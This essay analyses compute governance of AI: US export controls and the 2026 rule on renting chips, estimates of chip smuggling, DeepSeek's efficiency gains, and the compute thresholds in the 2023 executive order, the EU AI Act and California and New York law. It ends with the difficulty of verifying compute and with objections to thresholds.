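The bureau finally addressed the renting of chips in a rule filed on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, a realistic rate for training, those chips would need slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is therefore far below what a leading developer uses. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work across them.

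The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, though news reports disagreed about the date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, reported a 90-day delay. The 90 days come from section 744.24(b)(3), which the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They apply to data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies, which have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

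That penalty makes the supply of more chips depend on who uses them. The bureau still controls the chips themselves and did not declare renting to be an export. A data centre that needs new hardware every year or two has good reason to comply. The rule also covers later changes of use and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers.

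Limits on renting chips will be harder to enforce than limits on shipping them. A data centre can change its customers overnight without moving any equipment, and a customer can hide its ownership behind a shell company. Hwang was right that chips give a government something physical to control, but for rented chips the useful information is in the cloud company's customer records.

### How much gets through

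There are no sales figures for smuggled chips, so estimates of the illegal trade span a wide range. Relying heavily on press reports, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors said a single network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. It was illegal to sell these chips in China, but they are small, valuable and easy to relabel, which makes them much harder to monitor than the factories that produce them.

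China still produced few AI chips of its own in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about 80% of an H100's rated speed. At that speed, 200,000 chips would equal roughly 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone was using by December. Kessler had a reason to favor a low estimate, since it made his office's controls look effective. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, but even that would provide far less computing power than OpenAI was using in December 2025.

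In a 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had around 75% of the combined performance and China had 15%. This fivefold ratio is rough, because the researchers thought they had captured only 10–20% of the world's total and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their systems. The dataset also counts chips by location, so China's share excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

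At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Late in 2026 they were still some months behind. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. Chinese developers have done somewhat better than that, probably because a follower can learn from published research and from the leading models' outputs.

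Neither gap measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large either gap would have been without them. American companies already had more money and more chips before 2022. Chinese companies bought the H800 legally for months, and many smuggled chips or rented access to them. The evidence therefore only covers limits that companies could get around and that changed almost every year.

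CSIS has published arguments on both sides. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argued in 2025 that the controls take away revenue that American companies would spend on research, and that they push China to build its own chip industry. A member of Congress had passed on a similar warning about the 2022 rules, that Chinese products would replace American ones. China's existing commitment to self-sufficiency weakens the second argument. Hwang himself describes a 2014 Chinese plan to put $100–150 billion into the industry. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which that plan had not done. Chinese technology companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them, and had little reason to help Huawei improve its software.

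Allen, also at CSIS, blames the failures on late rules and weak enforcement rather than on the idea of export controls. He treats Huawei's stock of TSMC dies as evidence for tighter checks, since SMIC could not have made so many. His reading seems the stronger one for the period up to 2025, when limits on equipment held back Chinese output far more than any lack of demand did. It is less reassuring about the long run, because equipment controls delay China's progress and China is spending heavily to catch up.

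### DeepSeek and Hwang's warning

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best available test of Hwang's warning that worry about access to chips would spur research into methods that need fewer chips. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed nearly as well as the leading American models of the time. The company reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

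The export rules fairly clearly influenced DeepSeek's research on the H800, the chip with slowed links. To cope with the slower links, the company's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and arranged the work so that the chips calculated while data was in transit. In a 2025 paper, they described the reduced link speed as a challenge and explained how they had designed the model around it, for instance by limiting how many machines each piece of text was sent to.

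It is less clear that the export controls caused DeepSeek's overall gain in efficiency. Its V3 model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but developers with plenty of chips were also using this technique because it saves money. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency.

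DeepSeek's own statements suggest that chips still mattered even as methods improved. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods were then less efficient. A year later, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more.

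Hwang was right about the incentive, but so far it has weakened the controls less than he warned. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers with many more chips could use them too.

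## Measuring compute and setting legal thresholds

Hwang wrote that hardware is easier to monitor than software or data, but he did not explain how anyone would do the monitoring. Sastry and colleagues examined this in much more detail in February 2024. Their paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and it gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI:

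- It is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips, in a data centre that can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. When the paper came out, TSMC made most advanced AI chips, using ASML's machines, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

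Much of this is already in Hwang's paper. Concentration corresponds to his "more centralized", and detectability to his "more able to be monitored". Excludability matches "less able to evade" more loosely, because it means keeping people from getting hardware rather than catching those who break a rule. Quantifiability is not in Hwang's paper, though OpenAI had pointed it out in 2018, and it turned out to matter most for legislation. Sastry and colleagues also rate each input on each property, a comparison Hwang had only sketched. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements.

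The paper describes three uses for compute in policy. A government could gain visibility into AI development, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs. It could change the allocation of compute, for example by giving academics time on public AI supercomputers. It could also use chips for enforcement, perhaps by requiring hardware that slows communication with chips outside an approved group, to prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster without permission. Sastry and colleagues call such built-in controls highly speculative, and they disagree about which of their ideas are desirable.

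"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also warns that monitoring could expose private activity and trade secrets, and that a regulator holding every developer's training plans would attract spies. Controls could slow economic growth and concentrate power in governments or in companies that influence them. They might also fail, because algorithms improve, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and buyers have reason to evade the rules or build a separate supply chain. The paper therefore recommends exempting consumer hardware. The rules would then cover a small share of chips, since data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all those made in 2022.

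A footnote in the paper credits Hwang as "among the first to highlight its significance", though in less detail than the paper itself. The paper came out after the 2022 export controls and a 2023 executive order on AI, so it cannot have prompted either. Some of its authors had already published related proposals, including identity checks on large cloud customers. The order adopted those checks, but that doesn't establish that the White House took the idea from those earlier proposals.

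### Compute as a lever and as a measure

Through export controls, a government changes what developers can do by deciding who gets chips. A compute threshold instead uses the amount of compute to determine which models the law covers, and the duties that follow may have nothing to do with chips. Sastry and colleagues draw this distinction in their discussion of quantifiability, and add that hardware records can help a regulator check whether a developer has crossed a threshold.

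Hwang argued for using compute to govern AI, but it would be too generous to say he predicted legal thresholds. Thresholds do rely on his premise that compute is a main input to AI, since a count of calculations would otherwise be a useless guide to a model's abilities. But they don't depend on his evidence about market concentration. If a thousand companies made AI chips, export controls would be unworkable, while a threshold could still work as long as developers reported their totals honestly.

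A government can combine the two. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have done so with an export control on model weights that started at 10^26 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme based on the same threshold. This is closer to Hwang's idea, because control over chips would be the means of enforcing the scheme.

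### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the US government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, because such models need far less compute and might help someone design a biological weapon. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, but one model appeared to have passed the biological threshold.

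The order also required reports on computing clusters, including their location and total power. A cluster counted if it sat in a single data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

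This part of the order tracked hardware directly, so it fits Hwang's argument better than the threshold for models does.

Few organisations could have reached 10^26 operations at the time. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting that much compute at at least $100 million, but they based this figure on GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would have cost about $520 million.

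President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. The figure of 10^26 remained in use because state legislators adopted it.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. This threshold is about 20 million times the roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP used to train AlexNet in 2012. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic data count toward it, as well as the main training run, according to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*.

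Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, so the duty can begin before training ends.

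A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, which compute alone is enough to trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The argument must be about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

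The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. It can change the threshold without reopening the whole law, through a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act. The threshold was unchanged in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require changes and order a company to withdraw or recall a model. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. The office sent its first formal requests for information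 on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

Staffing may limit how much of this the office can do. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

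### State laws, and how many models are covered

California and New York have passed laws with a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws' heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that trains one very large model is exempt from them.

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Revoked January 2025 |
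| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Due to take effect January 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

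Nobody has a reliable count of how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025, and the number above 10^26 was much smaller. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models as long as training compute keeps growing. Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times the EU's threshold.

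A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them. It would also release developers of older models from their duties, even though those models had become no safer.

### Who checks the numbers

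Computing power has proved harder to verify than to measure or report, though Sastry and colleagues wrote that it can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures, and that no government has an independent technical way to confirm them or to detect unreported training runs.

Counting chips would help only partly. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its owner is training a model, serving customers or doing something unrelated to AI. The chips receive only low-level instructions, which don't reveal this either. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to find out, such as chips that keep secure logs of their work, but these are still research proposals.

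Billing records are more practical for now. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so a regulator could use a customer's bills to estimate an upper limit on its training compute. If the limit fell below 10^25, the customer could not have crossed the threshold on those chips. A higher figure would not prove that it had, since the customer might have been running finished models. The method works less well when a developer owns its data centres or splits a training run between several suppliers.

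*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, including about compute. Hwang's claim therefore holds for factories and large data centres, but it is much weaker for how people use the chips, which regulators need to know to apply a compute threshold.

### Objections to thresholds

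Compute is a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts after training with fewer than 10^23 operations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker pointed out that recent small language models often outperform much larger ones from a year earlier, as Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train, a fifth as many as Falcon 180B. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were likely to fail, and preferred thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

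In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute, as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. A developer's obligations would then depend on tests of the model itself. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure.

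Using the threshold as a first filter deals well with harmless models above it, since a closer look can clear them. But it misses dangerous models below the threshold. The EU's power to designate individual models helps with those, but only if officials notice them.

DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched the leading models of its day. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the EU threshold. Better algorithms will make such cases more common. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute, because leading developers use the better algorithms too. Their argument is strong if the aim is to monitor those developers, but weak if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous in a model trained with little compute.

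Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates a similar gap. The EU's total includes the compute that generates synthetic training data, but Recital 111 does not mention the compute that trained the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

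*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the thresholds counts inference. Reasoning models give better answers when they do more calculations on a problem, so a developer or user can get better results from a model without adding to its training total. Heim raised this in 2024 after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also reports disagreement about which calculations a threshold should include.

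Adding inference compute to the total would be awkward because it depends on how people use a model after release, and a popular but harmless chatbot could use an enormous amount. It would be more sensible to let evaluators test a model with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful for initial screening, but not for governing what happens after training.

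### Duties before release

Hwang expected regulators to place more duties on developers before their models were widely distributed, and the EU and California have done so. The EU requires developers to assess and mitigate risks, and California requires them to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Neither requires a licence before release, so the duties are lighter than those for a new medicine.

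Hwang's reason was that companies would find it hard to recall faulty models once they had built them into chips. Biden's order was instead concerned with national security, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from highly capable models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". That wording comes closest to Hwang's worry about flaws in widely distributed products, but it applies whether or not anyone can repair the model.

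EU lawmakers assumed that recalling a model would sometimes be possible, since they gave the Commission the power to order it. They also expected people to understand a model's capabilities better once it was on the market, which is a reason to keep supervising it after release.

The academic case for regulation follows Hwang's reasoning more closely than the EU's rules do. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on how people use AI are not enough, because people can copy or steal a model's weights and run them on hardware that is hard to find. The EU does not base its systemic-risk duties on that problem, so a developer that can switch off its model in minutes has the same duties as one that has published the weights.
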